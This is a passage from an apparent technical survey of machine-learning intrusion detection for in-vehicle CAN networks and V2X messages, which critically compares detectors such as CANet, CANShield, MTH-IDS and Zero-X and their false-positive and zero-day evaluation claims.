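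Real gaps are less regular. Blevins, Moriano and colleagues (2021), in *Time-Based CAN Intrusion Detection Benchmark*, measured them on a real car. For one ID, the standard deviation was 352 milliseconds because the recordings contained a few long pauses, including one of three minutes. After they removed the most extreme gaps, it fell to about 1 millisecond. With a standard deviation of 352 milliseconds, the attack in the example would produce a z-score of −0.01, and the detector would miss it.

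Blevins and colleagues tested four timing methods on fabrication attacks. Fitting a Gaussian reached an F1 of only 0.26, even without the outliers, while counting frames reached 0.99. The best version of the counting method raises an alarm when the last six frames arrive within 3.5 normal gaps. In the example, six frames normally span five gaps, or 50 milliseconds. Under attack they span 25, which is below the limit of 35. The comparison isn't perfectly fair because the Gaussian method required three suspicious gaps in a row to raise an alarm, but the difference is so large that the z-score is better as an illustration than as a detector of single gaps.

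Even an F1 of 0.99 leaves many false alarms. The precision and recall that Blevins and colleagues report imply that the counting method wrongly flagged roughly 870 of 1.5 million normal frames. That is less than 0.06%, but the recordings last about 12 minutes, so it amounts to about 70 false alerts a minute. Blevins and colleagues also chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 on labelled attacks, which inflates the result.

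In a masquerade attack, the false frames keep the 10-millisecond gap, so the z-score is zero and the count is right. Blevins and colleagues therefore excluded the masquerade attacks in their ROAD dataset from the test.

A model of signals might still catch a masquerade. Suppose the attacker reports a front left wheel speed of 30 km/h while the car drives straight ahead at 80. A model that has learned how the four wheel speeds move together would estimate about 80 from the other three. If its squared error on normal traffic rarely exceeds 4, an error of (30 − 80)² = 2,500 would clearly trigger an alarm. A false reading of 79 would give an error of 1 and go unnoticed, though it would probably do little harm. The method also depends on the other wheel speeds being genuine, and it cannot check a signal that is unrelated to any other.

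### Four ways to model normal traffic

A one-class boundary encloses the normal data, and the detector flags whatever falls outside. The usual version is the one-class support vector machine, which Koltai and colleagues also tested. Its anomaly score can be written as:

score(x) = ρ − Σ αᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²)

The xᵢ are training windows on or outside the boundary, each with a weight αᵢ. The exponential is 1 if the new window x equals xᵢ and shrinks towards 0 as they move apart, and γ controls how fast it shrinks. The sum is therefore large in the middle of the normal data. When it drops below ρ, the score turns positive and x lies outside the boundary. The engineer chooses in advance roughly what share of the training data may lie outside, because a boundary that enclosed every unusual window would be too loose.

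Isolation forests work the other way round and measure how easy a window is to separate from the rest. The software builds many random trees, 200 in Hegde and colleagues' detector. Each tree picks a feature and a cut-off at random, splits the windows into two groups, and repeats this until the windows are isolated or the tree reaches a depth limit. An unusual window tends to end up alone after few splits. The score is:

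s(x) = 2^(−h(x)/c(n))

Here h(x) is the average number of splits needed to isolate x, and c(n) is the number expected for a typical window when each tree contains n windows. For n = 256, c is about 10.2. A window that needs 4 splits scores 0.76, and one that needs 12 scores 0.44. The calculation is mostly comparisons between two numbers, so it suits weak hardware.

An autoencoder is a neural network in two parts. The encoder φ compresses the input into fewer numbers, and the decoder ψ tries to rebuild the input from them. Training minimises the reconstruction error on normal traffic:

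error(x) = ‖x − ψ(φ(x))‖²

The compressed version is too small to store everything, so the autoencoder has to use regularities in the traffic, such as the fact that one wheel speed can be worked out from the others. When traffic breaks such a regularity, the error between the rebuilt input and the real one rises. An autoencoder with too much capacity may learn to copy even abnormal input, so designers need to choose its size with some care.

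Sequence predictors forecast instead of rebuilding. A network f sees the last w messages and predicts the next one, and the error is the distance between prediction and reality:

error(t) = ‖xₜ − f(xₜ₋w, …, xₜ₋₁)‖²

A model that predicts each value from past values catches sudden jumps well. But once an attack is under way, the false values become part of the history it predicts from. *CANet* (Hanselmann, Dormann and colleagues, 2019) reports that a predictor typically caught the first few messages of an attack and then accepted the rest as normal.

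### CANet: one memory per message ID

Hanselmann and colleagues designed CANet, an earlier system, to learn how signals in different messages depend on one another. This is difficult because frames arrive one at a time and each ID carries different signals at a different rate, whereas an ordinary neural network requires the same inputs at every step.

CANet gives each ID its own LSTM, a kind of recurrent network that keeps a memory of earlier inputs. When a frame arrives, only the LSTM for its ID processes it and updates its part of a shared vector. The rest of the vector still holds the latest state of the other IDs. Further layers pass the whole vector through a bottleneck and reconstruct the current value of every signal. The error is the squared difference between the signals in the new frame and their reconstructions. In a version with 20 signals and ten memory values per signal, the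 shared vector has 200 entries, and the layers after it have 100, 19 and 20 units.

Each signal has its own threshold, set at the 99.99th percentile of its errors on held-out normal data, so about one normal reading in 10,000 produces an error above it. CANet raises an alarm if any signal's error exceeds its threshold. With 20 independent signals, the chance of at least one false warning would be about 0.2% at any moment. In test recordings without attacks, CANet wrongly flagged between 0.4% and 1% of messages. One reason may be that a signal's warning stays on until the next frame with the same ID, so one false warning can also cover the frames in between. Hanselmann and colleagues point out that false positives become more likely as the number of signals grows, and that a detector in a real vehicle would need to avoid them altogether.

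The shared vector is most clearly useful in a playback attack, which replaces a signal with values recorded earlier. The replayed values and the way they change look realistic, so a detector can recognize the attack only by comparing them with the other signals, which reflect what the car is currently doing. On data from a real test vehicle, CANet flagged 88% of the attacked messages, compared with 13% for a predictor that uses one ID and 8% for an autoencoder that uses one signal.

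These results come from favourable conditions. Hanselmann and colleagues chose 20 signals that each had at least one related signal, assumed that someone had already decoded the payloads, and tested only about ten attack intervals of each type on the real vehicle's data. CANet also detected just 18% of the messages in periods when an attacker had silenced an ECU, an attack that a simple timer for each ID would detect better. CANet doesn't take time as an input, so a missing message shows up only indirectly, as the rest of the traffic drifts away from a state that CANet hasn't updated recently.

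### CANShield: signals arranged as an image

CANShield, from Shahriar and colleagues, replaces the separate networks with image processing. It arranges the signals in a grid with one row per signal and one column per time step. Each frame updates only some of the signals, so CANShield fills the rest of each new column with the last known values. It also puts strongly related signals in neighbouring rows, because its convolutional networks process small patches of an image and so learn relations between neighbours most easily.

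Fast changes in traffic are visible only at fine time resolution, while others take longer to show. CANShield therefore makes three images of the same traffic, each 50 columns wide. The first uses every time step, the second every fifth and the third every tenth, so they cover 50, 250 and 500 messages. A separate autoencoder reconstructs each image. Shahriar and colleagues start training the second autoencoder from the finished weights of the first, and the third from those of the second, which in most cases reduces the number of training rounds by about 30%.

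A simple average of the errors over the whole image could hide one false signal among many genuine ones. CANShield uses three steps instead:

1. It marks each cell whose error exceeds the 95th percentile for that signal in normal traffic.
2. It counts the marked cells in each row and flags the signal if the count exceeds the 99th percentile of normal counts.
3. It takes the share of flagged signals as the score for that image, averages the scores of the three images, and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a final threshold.

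For example, if the three autoencoders flag 4, 2 and 3 of 20 signals, their scores are 0.20, 0.10 and 0.15, which average 0.15. An engineer can also see which signals the detector flagged, which helps in an investigation.

Shahriar and colleagues tested CANShield on the synthetic dataset that Hanselmann and colleagues had published with CANet. The table gives recall for both systems, and for the two simpler models:

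| Attack | CANet | CANShield | Predictor for one ID | Autoencoder for one signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal held at a constant value | 95.5% | 48.6% | 33.0% | 35.5% |
| Signal drifts slowly from the truth | 76.5% | 42.7% | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| Recorded values played back | 90.5% | 68.9% | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| ECU silenced | 61.3% | 78.1% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Extra frames at high frequency | 90.1% | 98.8% | 64.4% | 68.8% |

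CANet does better on the three masquerade attacks in the upper rows, and CANShield does better on suspension and fabrication. Their average areas under the curve are almost identical, at 0.951 and 0.952. But the recall figures are not strictly comparable, because CANet classifies single messages and CANShield classifies windows. CANet also had a higher false-positive rate on the constant-value attack, at 2.5% compared with 0.9% for CANShield.

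Neither detector was trained on attacks, but Shahriar and colleagues chose CANShield's percentiles, image width and combination of images based on how well they performed on labelled attacks. A manufacturer would also need to decide which signals to protect, since CANShield can't cover all of the hundreds in a real car. For a test on data from a real vehicle, Shahriar and colleagues used their knowledge of the attacks to choose the signals. They picked the seven that the attacks had manipulated and added two related signals for each.

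### What designs from 2025 and 2026 changed

The newer designs keep these basic models and mostly change their inputs and how much computing they need. For example, Hegde and colleagues' detector normalises the data for each ID separately. This gives some of the benefit of a separate model per ID but requires only one model and a table of means and standard deviations.

Detectors can also use transformers, the architecture behind large language models. Gyftodimos, Chiotis and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal transformer CAN encoder with federated lightweight heads for anomaly detection*, sort frames by ID and cut them into windows of 15. Each frame is represented by its eight payload bytes and the time since the previous frame with that ID. A small transformer turns each window into 64 numbers. A set of decision trees then uses these numbers to estimate what share of the window is normal and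 what share belongs to each of three attack types. The model can thus learn from both timing and payload, whereas CANet's input did not include timing.

The trees are trained on labelled attacks as well as normal traffic, even though the title refers to anomaly detection. The windows also delay detection, because they don't overlap and each must collect 15 messages. A message sent every 10 milliseconds fills a window in 150 milliseconds, but one sent once a second takes 15 seconds. A 15-second delay is fine for a report to the manufacturer but far too long to prevent a dangerous manoeuvre.

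Gyftodimos and colleagues also use federated learning, which spreads the training over several participants, such as cars or ECUs. Each participant trains a few new trees on its own traffic and sends only the trees and their test results to a server, which adds the best trees to the shared model. This could help a manufacturer train a detector on traffic from many drivers while uploading less of their data.

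Khandelwal and Shreejith put two detectors on one chip. The first uses each frame's ID and payload to classify it as normal or as one of several known attacks. The second, a convolutional autoencoder trained only on normal traffic, looks for unusual sequences of IDs and is meant to catch attacks that the first was not trained on. It takes 100 IDs in binary form and reconstructs them, and its anomaly score is the number of bits that differ between the input and the reconstruction. Khandelwal and Shreejith acknowledge that it may miss an attack that changes only payloads, because it does not read them.

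### Running the model on a car's hardware

Althunayyan, Javed and Rana (2025) argue in *A Survey of Learning-Based Intrusion Detection Systems for In-Vehicle Network* that researchers should judge a detector by its running time and memory use as well as its accuracy. According to Khandelwal and Shreejith, most published models process recorded messages in large batches on powerful graphics processors, whereas a car has to process messages as they arrive, on a small chip.

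In *FAST-IDS*, Devika, Hari and colleagues (2025) compressed a neural network in two steps. They first ranked its convolutional filters by the sum of their absolute weights, deleted the lowest 40%, and trained the rest for another ten rounds. Then they quantised the network, which means storing its numbers at lower precision. With 8 bits, for instance, weights between −1 and 1 can take only 256 values, so each step is about 0.008 and a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.502. Together, the two steps made the model 77.2% smaller and about 50% faster, but reduced its performance by about 5%. In a comparison, deleting filters at random reduced performance by 16%.

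On a Jetson Nano, a small computer from Nvidia, the compressed FAST-IDS still used 3,353 MiB of memory, most of what the board has. Devika and colleagues report a detection time of 0.195 seconds per vehicle, which is the 102.6 seconds it took to process 10,000 message sequences divided by the 526 simulated vehicles that sent them. (Their conclusion gives 0.195 milliseconds, but their tables give 195 milliseconds.) At that rate, checking 20 vehicles within radio range once each would take about four seconds. FAST-IDS examines V2X messages, not CAN frames, so its speed is weak evidence of how fast a detector on the bus would be. Devika and colleagues did not measure energy use.

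Measurements for the detectors on the CAN bus look better:

| Detector | Hardware | Time | Memory | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devika and colleagues, FAST-IDS (V2X) | Jetson Nano | 195 ms per vehicle | 3,353 MiB in use | not measured |
| Shahriar and colleagues, CANShield | Raspberry Pi | 10 ms per decision | 525 KB | not measured |
| Khandelwal and Shreejith, classifier | FPGA | 0.25 ms per frame | not given | 0.8 mJ per frame |
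| Khandelwal and Shreejith, autoencoder | FPGA | 0.42 ms per 100 frames | not given | 1.1 mJ per 100 frames |

CANShield is much smaller than CANet, which needs 8,718 KB. CANShield takes 10 milliseconds per calculation on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, and 1 millisecond on a laptop. Shahriar and colleagues had set a goal of 2 milliseconds, which only the laptop met. On a bus with 2,000 frames a second, 20 frames arrive during one calculation on the Raspberry Pi, so the detector could not produce a new result for every frame. That may be acceptable for a model that looks at up to 500 messages at once.

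Khandelwal and Shreejith achieve their short times by using quantisation to 8 bits or fewer and an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure for a particular calculation. At 2,000 frames a second, the classifier would be busy half the time and draw about 1.6 watts. The autoencoder would run only 20 times a second and draw about 0.02 watts. Both measurements come from a development board, and a carmaker would have to pay for such a chip in every vehicle.

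The autoencoder also has to collect a block of frames before it can score them. At the same 2,000 frames a second, its 100 frames take 50 milliseconds to arrive and less than half a millisecond to score, so a faster chip would hardly speed up the alarm. Khandelwal and Shreejith tried shorter blocks of 10 and 50 frames, but the autoencoder learned the normal patterns less well.

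## Detecting attacks that were absent from training

Khandelwal and Shreejith paired their classifier with an autoencoder because the classifier can recognise only the kinds of attack in its training data. Attackers change their methods, so researchers want detectors that also catch unknown attacks. Many papers report success against "zero-days", but their tests vary widely in how new the attacks were.

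### Three meanings of "unknown"

In the mildest sense, an attack absent from training is a variant of a known one. For example, a flood might use several message IDs when the floods in the training data each used only one. The mechanism is the same, so the training examples still help.

A new type of attack on the same vehicle is harder to detect. For example, the training data might contain only floods and random frames, while the attacker sends false engine-speed readings under the usual ID. The labelled attacks may be of little use, but the detector can still compare the readings with that car's normal traffic.

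Finally, an attack may look normal in every feature the detector measures, as a masquerade does when the detector measures only IDs and timing. If those features have the same distribution in attack and normal traffic, any threshold flags the same share of both. A detector with a false-positive rate of 1% would then catch 1% of the attack traffic, however well it was trained. Whether an attack is unknown in this sense depends on the detector as well as the attack.

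### Why a classifier gives new attacks old names

A typical neural classifier computes a score z for each class and turns the scores into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

The probabilities always add up to 100%, so none is left over for "something else". In this invented example, one frame fits the class "normal" fairly well and the other fits no class at all:

| Class | Scores, familiar frame | Scores, unfamiliar frame | Probability for both frames |
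|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.0 | −5.0 | 77.4% |
| Random frames | 0.5 | −6.5 | 17.3% |
| Flood | −1.0 | −8.0 | 3.9% |
| False engine speed | −2.0 | −9.0 | 1.4% |

Every score for the unfamiliar frame is 7 lower, but the formula depends only on the differences between scores, so the classifier labels both frames "normal" with the same confidence. Decision trees have a similar limitation, because every path through a tree ends at a class from the training data.

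Misclassifying an unseen attack matters most when the nearest class is "normal", because the detector then raises no alarm. If the nearest class is another attack, the detector still raises an alarm but names the wrong attack, which could lead an intrusion response system to pick the wrong countermeasure.

Althunayyan and colleagues conclude that none of the classifiers for known attacks in their survey can detect new attacks, or even variants of the attacks they were trained on. This is a little too strong, since a classifier can detect a variant that is similar enough to its training examples. They add that labelling attack traffic is slow and error-prone. They count 27 papers on unknown attacks and say that such detectors typically learn from normal traffic alone. But the category is loose enough to include a system in which a network predicts the next payload and a separate classifier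 sorts the prediction errors into "normal" and "attack", which would ordinarily require labelled attacks.

### Three remedies

The simplest remedy is to train the model on normal traffic only. Without attack classes, the model can't misclassify a new attack as a known one, but it also can't identify the type of attack it detects.

Open-set recognition keeps the names but allows the classifier to answer "none of these". Amara korba, Boualouache and Ghamri-Doudane (2024), in *Zero-X*, apply it to internet traffic between vehicles and to roadside computing equipment. Their classifier converts each malicious flow, a series of packets between the same two endpoints, into a point f(x). Training pulls flows from the same attack together around a centre μₖ with spread σₖ. The distance from a new flow to class k, in a space with d dimensions, is:

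Dₖ(x) = ‖f(x) − μₖ‖² / (2σₖ²) + d log σₖ

Suppose there are two known attacks with centres at (0, 0) and (6, 0), both with a spread of 1. A new flow lands at (3, 8). Its distance to each centre is (3² + 8²) / 2 = 36.5. An ordinary classifier would give each attack 50%. If no training flow was farther than 5 from its own centre, an open-set classifier instead reports an unknown attack. (The printed algorithm compares the distance with its limit the wrong way round. The text describes a confidence score, for which the comparison would be correct, so this is probably a slip in notation.)

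The remaining remedy pairs a classifier with an anomaly detector, and systems differ in how they connect the two. In *MTH-IDS* (Yang, Moubayed and Shami, 2021), the classifier runs first and passes everything it labels as normal to an anomaly detector. Zero-X reverses this order. An autoencoder trained on normal traffic picks out suspicious flows, and only those reach the open-set classifier. Khandelwal and Shreejith run their two detectors in parallel, and either can raise an alarm.

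When either detector can raise an alarm, each can catch attacks that the other misses, but their false alarms add up. If each wrongly flags 1% of normal traffic, independently of the other, the pair wrongly flags 1.99%. In Zero-X, by contrast, an attack that the autoencoder misses never reaches the classifier. The classifier also can't cancel the autoencoder's false alarms, because it has no class for normal traffic.

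### Withholding one attack type

Researchers can't test a detector on attacks that nobody has invented yet, so they imitate the situation with recorded ones:

1. Remove every example of one attack type from the training data.
2. Train the detector and set its thresholds on what remains.
3. Test it on the removed attack, together with normal traffic that also stayed out of training.
4. Repeat this for each attack type.

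Amara korba and colleagues discuss the few earlier studies of zero-day attacks on vehicles, of which only the one by Yang and colleagues included experiments specifically on zero-day scenarios. The anomaly stage of MTH-IDS groups similar items in the training data, which includes labelled attacks, into clusters. Each cluster gets the label that most of its members have, and a new item gets the label of its nearest cluster. If less than 93.3% of that cluster has the majority label, another classifier, trained on earlier mistakes, decides the new item's label.

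Since this stage learns from attacks, it isn't an anomaly detector in the usual sense. It relies on an assumption that Yang and colleagues state openly: a new attack resembles known attacks more than it resembles normal traffic. On recordings from a car's CAN bus, the assumption held up well:

| Withheld attack | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood | 100% | 0.0% | 1.000 |
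| False engine speed | 100% | 0.003% | 1.000 |
| False gear | 100% | 0.449% | 0.997 |
| Random frames | 73.1% | 0.057% | 0.844 |

The average F1 was 0.963. But when the false gear messages were left out of training, the false engine-speed messages were still there, and the dataset's creators had produced both by adding frames with one particular ID at the same rate. The false gear messages were therefore closer to a variant of a known attack than to a new type. Random frames were the hardest to detect because some random values look like normal ones.

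For traffic outside the car, Yang and colleagues used a dataset from an ordinary computer network because few public recordings from vehicles existed. They withheld each of 14 attack types from training in turn, and the average F1 fell to 0.800. For cross-site scripting, a kind of web attack, the anomaly stage found 24 of 652 attacks but flagged 94 of 652 normal items. Yang and colleagues explain that this attack's data looks very similar to normal data. Changing the threshold would not fix this, at least with these features.

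The average hides this failure because it weights each attack by its number of test items, and three attack types account for 93% of those items. With equal weights, the average F1 would be about 0.755. The 100% recall for Heartbleed, an attack on encryption software, may be overstated because it rests on only 11 examples.

The false-positive rate is also much too high for a car. It averaged 13.9% over the 14 tests, while recall averaged 75.9%. Each test contained as many attacks as normal items, so about 84% of alarms were genuine. With 999 normal items for every attack, as in the scoring example at the start, only about one alarm in 180 would be genuine. Yang and colleagues report a false-positive rate of only 0.10% for known attacks, but the complete system sends everything the classifier labels normal to the anomaly stage, so a driver would probably experience a rate closer to 13.9%.

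The number of clusters was chosen by accuracy "on the test set". If that set included the withheld attack, its labels influenced the choice of model, and the attack was not fully unknown.

### Zero-X: recognising an attack as new

Amara Korba and colleagues used two datasets, one with attacks on roadside computing equipment and the other with attacks between vehicles. They withheld some attacks from training and tested whether the open-set classifier recognised the malicious flows as a new type. The table gives the share of flows from each withheld attack that it recognised as new when set to accept 85% of known attacks as known.

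| Withheld attack | Target | Recognised as new | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICMP flood | Roadside equipment | 100% | 1.000 |
| HTTP flood | Roadside equipment | 82.7% | 0.899 |
| UDP flood | Roadside equipment | 79.9% | 0.872 |
| Slow-rate denial of service | Roadside equipment | 1.7% | 0.116 |
| Slowloris | Vehicles | 88.0% | 0.931 |
| UDP flood | Vehicles | 27.1% | 0.557 |

The floods are named after the internet protocols they use. A slow-rate attack keeps many connections open for a long time until the server runs out of resources. The classifier almost never identified this attack as new. Its area under the curve was 0.116, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, which means it usually scored the withheld attack as more typical of known attacks than the known attacks themselves. Amara Korba and colleagues attribute this to the slow-rate attack's resemblance to the HTTP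 flood, which was in the training data.

Slowloris is one form of slow-rate attack. In the vehicle dataset, where training included no HTTP flood, the classifier recognised 88% of it as new. The datasets differ in other ways, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that how new an attack looks to the classifier depends heavily on which other attacks are in the training set.

Failing to recognise an attack as new is less serious than failing to detect it. The autoencoder in front of the classifier learns without any attack examples, and on the vehicle dataset it flagged 98.6% of malicious flows, with a false-positive rate of 3.9%. A slow-rate attack could therefore still raise an alarm, even if the classifier mislabelled it as an HTTP flood. Detection speed is also limited because the features summarise traffic over a period of time. Amara Korba and colleagues recommend 10 seconds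 when a short window is necessary. With one-second windows, accuracy fell to 83.2%.

On the computer-network dataset, Zero-X reports a recall of 98.4% on withheld attacks, compared with 75.9% for MTH-IDS. The system did worse than MTH-IDS on known attacks, at 93.4% compared with 99.8%. The paper gives no false-positive rates alongside these figures, and a detector can raise its recall by flagging more traffic, so we can't tell from this comparison which system is better.

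### The dual detector of "Deep Defence on Wheels"

Khandelwal and Shreejith were stricter than most about keeping attacks out of their autoencoder. They used only normal traffic to train it, to choose among versions of it and to set the threshold. They then tested it on three attacks recorded on each of two cars. In the "malfunction" attack, the attacker adds false frames with IDs chosen for the particular car. These are results by block of 100 frames:

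| Attack | Sonata: attack blocks flagged | Sonata: normal blocks flagged | Spark: attack blocks flagged | Spark: normal blocks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flooding | 412 of 415 | 0 of 585 | 442 of 442 | 10 of 558 |
| Fuzzing | 392 of 394 | 0 of 606 | 183 of 183 | 3 of 467 |
| Malfunction | 393 of 417 | 0 of 594 | 294 of 311 | 14 of 479 |

Recall is high for every attack. It is lowest for the malfunction attack, at about 94% on both cars, because that attack's messages look most like ordinary communication. A threshold that gives no false alarms in 150 blocks offers little reassurance, as the Chevrolet Spark results show. In that test, the autoencoder wrongly flagged 27 of 1,504 normal blocks, or 1.8%. At 2,000 frames a second, this would mean a false alarm about every three seconds. Those blocks come from recordings that also contain attacks, so the rate in undisturbed traffic may be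 lower.

The classifier is far less prone to false alarms than the autoencoder. On another dataset, it wrongly flagged 7 of 502,591 normal frames. Even this would produce about 100 false alarms an hour at the same traffic rate. But if both detectors ran on a car like the Spark, the autoencoder would produce most of the false alarms.

Khandelwal and Shreejith evaluated the two detectors separately, so their results don't include the recall or false-positive rate of the pair. The classifier had also trained on labelled examples of flooding, fuzzing and malfunction, so the autoencoder is only a second check for these attacks. A better test of the combination would withhold one attack from the training of both detectors and count the additional detections from the autoencoder. It would also include an attack that changes only payloads, which the autoencoder doesn't read. The classifier does read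 them but has learned only certain attacks, so Khandelwal and Shreejith don't guarantee that the pair would detect a payload-only attack.

### A detector with a baseline for each ID

Hegde and colleagues assume an attacker who can send frames with IDs that normally occur on the bus, so a list of permitted IDs gives no warning. Their detector, which standardises each feature against the normal values for the same ID, is well suited to this situation. They tested it on the Hyundai Sonata recordings and on ROAD, a dataset from a different car whose attacks reuse legitimate IDs. The table shows the isolation-forest version, with averages over up to three recordings per attack for ROAD:

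| Dataset and attack | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonata, false engine speed | 0.999 | 0.4% | 0.992 |
| Sonata, false gear | 0.998 | 3.2% | 0.946 |
| Sonata, random frames | 0.981 | 14.7% | 0.473 |
| Sonata, flood with a new ID | 0.010 | 5.5% | 0.017 |
| ROAD, false wheel speeds | 1.000 | 2.0% | 0.898 |
| ROAD, false speedometer reading | 1.000 | 3.8% | 0.698 |
| ROAD, reverse light off | 1.000 | 4.8% | 0.657 |
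| ROAD, reverse light on | 0.997 | 5.3% | 0.544 |
| ROAD, false coolant temperature | 1.000 | 2.4% | 0.265 |
| ROAD, fuzzing across IDs | 0.340 | 1.5% | 0.273 |

On attacks that target particular legitimate IDs, recall was at least 0.99 in every case, which is impressive for a detector that trains only on normal traffic. However, the F1 scores show that it also raised many false alarms. In the coolant-temperature test, an F1 of 0.265 with perfect recall means that only about 15% of the flagged windows contained an attack.

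The conditions on ROAD were also favourable because Hegde and colleagues calculated the baselines from the normal traffic at the start of each recording, just before the attack began. A car in use would need either recent traffic that was reliably free of attacks or an older baseline, which might fit less well.

The failures follow from the detector's design. A new ID has no baseline of its own, so the detector falls back on averages over all IDs, and the flood doesn't stand out from those. The detector flagged a smaller share of attack windows than of normal ones. Fuzzing across IDs spreads its frames over many messages, while the detector examines each ID separately. Hegde and colleagues tried to fix this by adding features calculated over the last 200 frames regardless of ID. The F1 for the flood rose from 0.02 to 0.50, but the false-positive rate rose to between 24% and 67%, too high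 to be useful in practice.

Timing was important for successful detection. For false engine-speed messages, the shortest gap between frames was the most informative feature, and removing it lowered F1 by 0.236. This feature would not help detect a masquerade attack with normal timing.

### What "training attack" means in the transfer table

Hegde and colleagues also publish a table of recall in which each row names a "training attack" and each column a test attack:

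| Training attack | Flood | Random frames | False engine speed | False gear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood | 0.010 | 0.235 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Random frames | 0.010 | 0.981 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| False engine speed | 0.000 | 0.039 | 0.999 | 0.000 |
| False gear | 0.000 | 0.194 | 0.001 | 0.998 |

The paper concludes that the model learns the pattern of a particular attack and doesn't generalize to others. This is puzzling because the paper also says that the detector trains only on normal traffic, which would give it no attack patterns to learn.

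The paper never defines "training attack". Each file in the Sonata dataset mixes one type of attack with normal traffic, and the values on the diagonal are identical to the recall in the main results. The row label therefore probably names the file that supplied the normal traffic for the baselines, the model and the threshold. "Trained on false gear" would then mean trained on the normal part of the false-gear recording.

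If so, the table measures transfer between recordings, and the near-zero values are more worrying. All the recordings come from the same car, so a baseline from one ought to work reasonably well on another. A drop in recall from 0.999 to 0.001 would mean that the detector depends on details of a single recording. Alternatively, attack traffic may have entered the training data, which would contradict the description of the method. Under either explanation, the results don't support the conclusion about attack shapes, and the table doesn't test detection of withheld attacks.

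The detector also failed when Hegde and colleagues moved it between four datasets without adjustment. In every transfer they tried, it flagged all normal traffic in the new dataset, even though the threshold was set for 1% false positives. Judged by recall alone, it would have looked perfect.

Shared IDs helped somewhat. Between the Sonata and the Kia Soul, which have 22 IDs in common, recall was 0.94 to 0.98, with a false-positive rate of 25% to 47%. The Chevrolet Spark shares only two or three IDs with the others, and transfers involving it had a false-positive rate of 100%. Recalibrating on normal traffic from the new dataset brought F1 back to between 0.66 and 0.88, except on one dataset, where it was 0.15. A separate model that ignored IDs averaged 0.144 over 30 pairs of training and test data. The detector therefore can't recognise normal traffic on an unfamiliar car, so its ability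 to spot unknown attacks there is of little use.

### What "detects zero-days" can mean in a paper

In security, a zero-day attack normally means one that exploits a weakness defenders don't yet know about. A public dataset can't contain one, because someone has already recorded and labelled every attack in it. The researchers also knew about these attacks when they designed their detectors, which can influence their choice of features even if they left the attacks out of the training data. A claim to have detected zero-day attacks in such a dataset can mean, at most, that the detector flagged certain known attack types it wasn't trained on, in particular recordings and at a particular false-positive rate.

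The number of attack types also limits how far such a result generalises. Yang and colleagues tested their anomaly stage on more than five million CAN frames, but these contained only four types of attack, two of them closely related. Another million frames of the same attacks would make the four scores more precise but would provide almost no evidence of how well the stage detects a fifth type.

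These qualifications are easily lost when papers cite each other. Khandelwal and Shreejith cite the MTH-IDS result as an F1 of 96.3% for unknown attacks, but omit the weaker result on random frames and the assumption that new attacks resemble old ones. They are more careful about their own work, where "unseen" means that an attack played no part in training, model selection or threshold setting. They add that their test attacks belong to established categories, so detecting them doesn't demonstrate real zero-day detection. A manufacturer choosing a detector would need a similarly clear definition, the recall and false-positive rate for each withheld attack at the same threshold, and a list of the attacks that stayed in the training data.

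## Detecting false messages sent between vehicles

Radio messages between vehicles carry proof of who sent them, unlike frames on the CAN bus. The sender may still be wrong or lying, so a detector for V2X messages has to judge their content.

### Why a valid signature is not enough

A car with V2X equipment broadcasts a status message about ten times a second that includes its position, speed, acceleration and heading. It can also send warnings about events such as traffic jams or bad weather.

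A car signs each message with a secret key and attaches a certificate, in which an authority vouches for the matching public key. The formats come from the standards IEEE 1609.2 and ETSI TS 103 097, which form the basis of vehicle credential systems, according to *Towards a Zero Trust Decentralized Identity Management System for Secure Autonomous Vehicles* (2025). Each car has a long-term certificate, but on the road it uses short-term ones called pseudonyms, which don't reveal its identity. The car changes pseudonyms from time to time so that someone with radio receivers along the road can't easily track it.

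A signature lets receivers reject messages from senders without credentials and detect any changes made in transit. But it does not confirm that a message is true, as Shahriar, Ansari and colleagues point out in *VEHIGAN*. A car with valid credentials can still sign a false position, which may come from a dishonest driver, a compromised ECU or a broken satellite receiver.

Engineers call sending false messages misbehaviour. ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Security; Misbehaviour Reporting service; Release 2* (2026), a specification from the European telecommunications standards body, defines the term to include false messages sent deliberately or by accident.

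### Checks against physics, history and surroundings

ETSI sorts the checks that a receiving car can make by what they compare the message with:

| Compared with | Example of a failed check | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing outside the message | Speed too high for the type of vehicle | Misses false values within the normal range |
| The sender's earlier messages of the same type | Change of position doesn't fit the reported speed | Misses a false track that is consistent over time |
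| A map or other local knowledge | Position inside a building | Misses a false position on a road |
| The receiver's own sensors | Position conflicts with radar | Covers only vehicles that the sensors can see |
| Other senders, or other types of message | Two vehicles claim the same position | May not reveal which sender is wrong |

Suppose a car reports that it is 100 metres along a straight road and travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h). In its next message, 0.1 seconds later, it reports the same speed and a position of 112 metres. The two positions imply a speed of:

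v = (112 − 100) / 0.1 = 120 m/s = 432 km/h

Each message is plausible on its own, but together they are not. At the reported speed, the car should have moved only 2.5 metres.

Positions from satellite navigation contain errors, so the check needs a tolerance. If each position has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 metre, the difference between two positions has a standard deviation of about 1.4 metres. The jump is 9.5 metres longer than expected, or nearly seven standard deviations, so random error is very unlikely to explain it.

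Other false messages take longer to detect. If a car keeps reporting the same position while claiming to drive at 25 metres per second, its position is off by only 2.5 metres after one message, which noise could explain, but by 25 metres after one second. If a car shifts every position by the same 50 metres, the differences between its positions remain correct, so the history check can't detect the shift. The receiver then needs a map, radar or another vehicle's messages.

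For warnings, ETSI suggests checking whether the sender's behavior matches what it reports. A car that reports dangerous weather should be near the place it describes and should slow down. A jam warning between midnight and 6 am is very unlikely on a road in normal conditions. Checking the time of day needs care, though, because a jam at 3 am may follow a crash, which makes the warning especially valuable.

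A receiver can also consider the sender's record. ETSI describes one research proposal that calculates trust in a reported event as:

trust = ρ × (average reported information quality) + (1 − ρ) × (trust in the sender)

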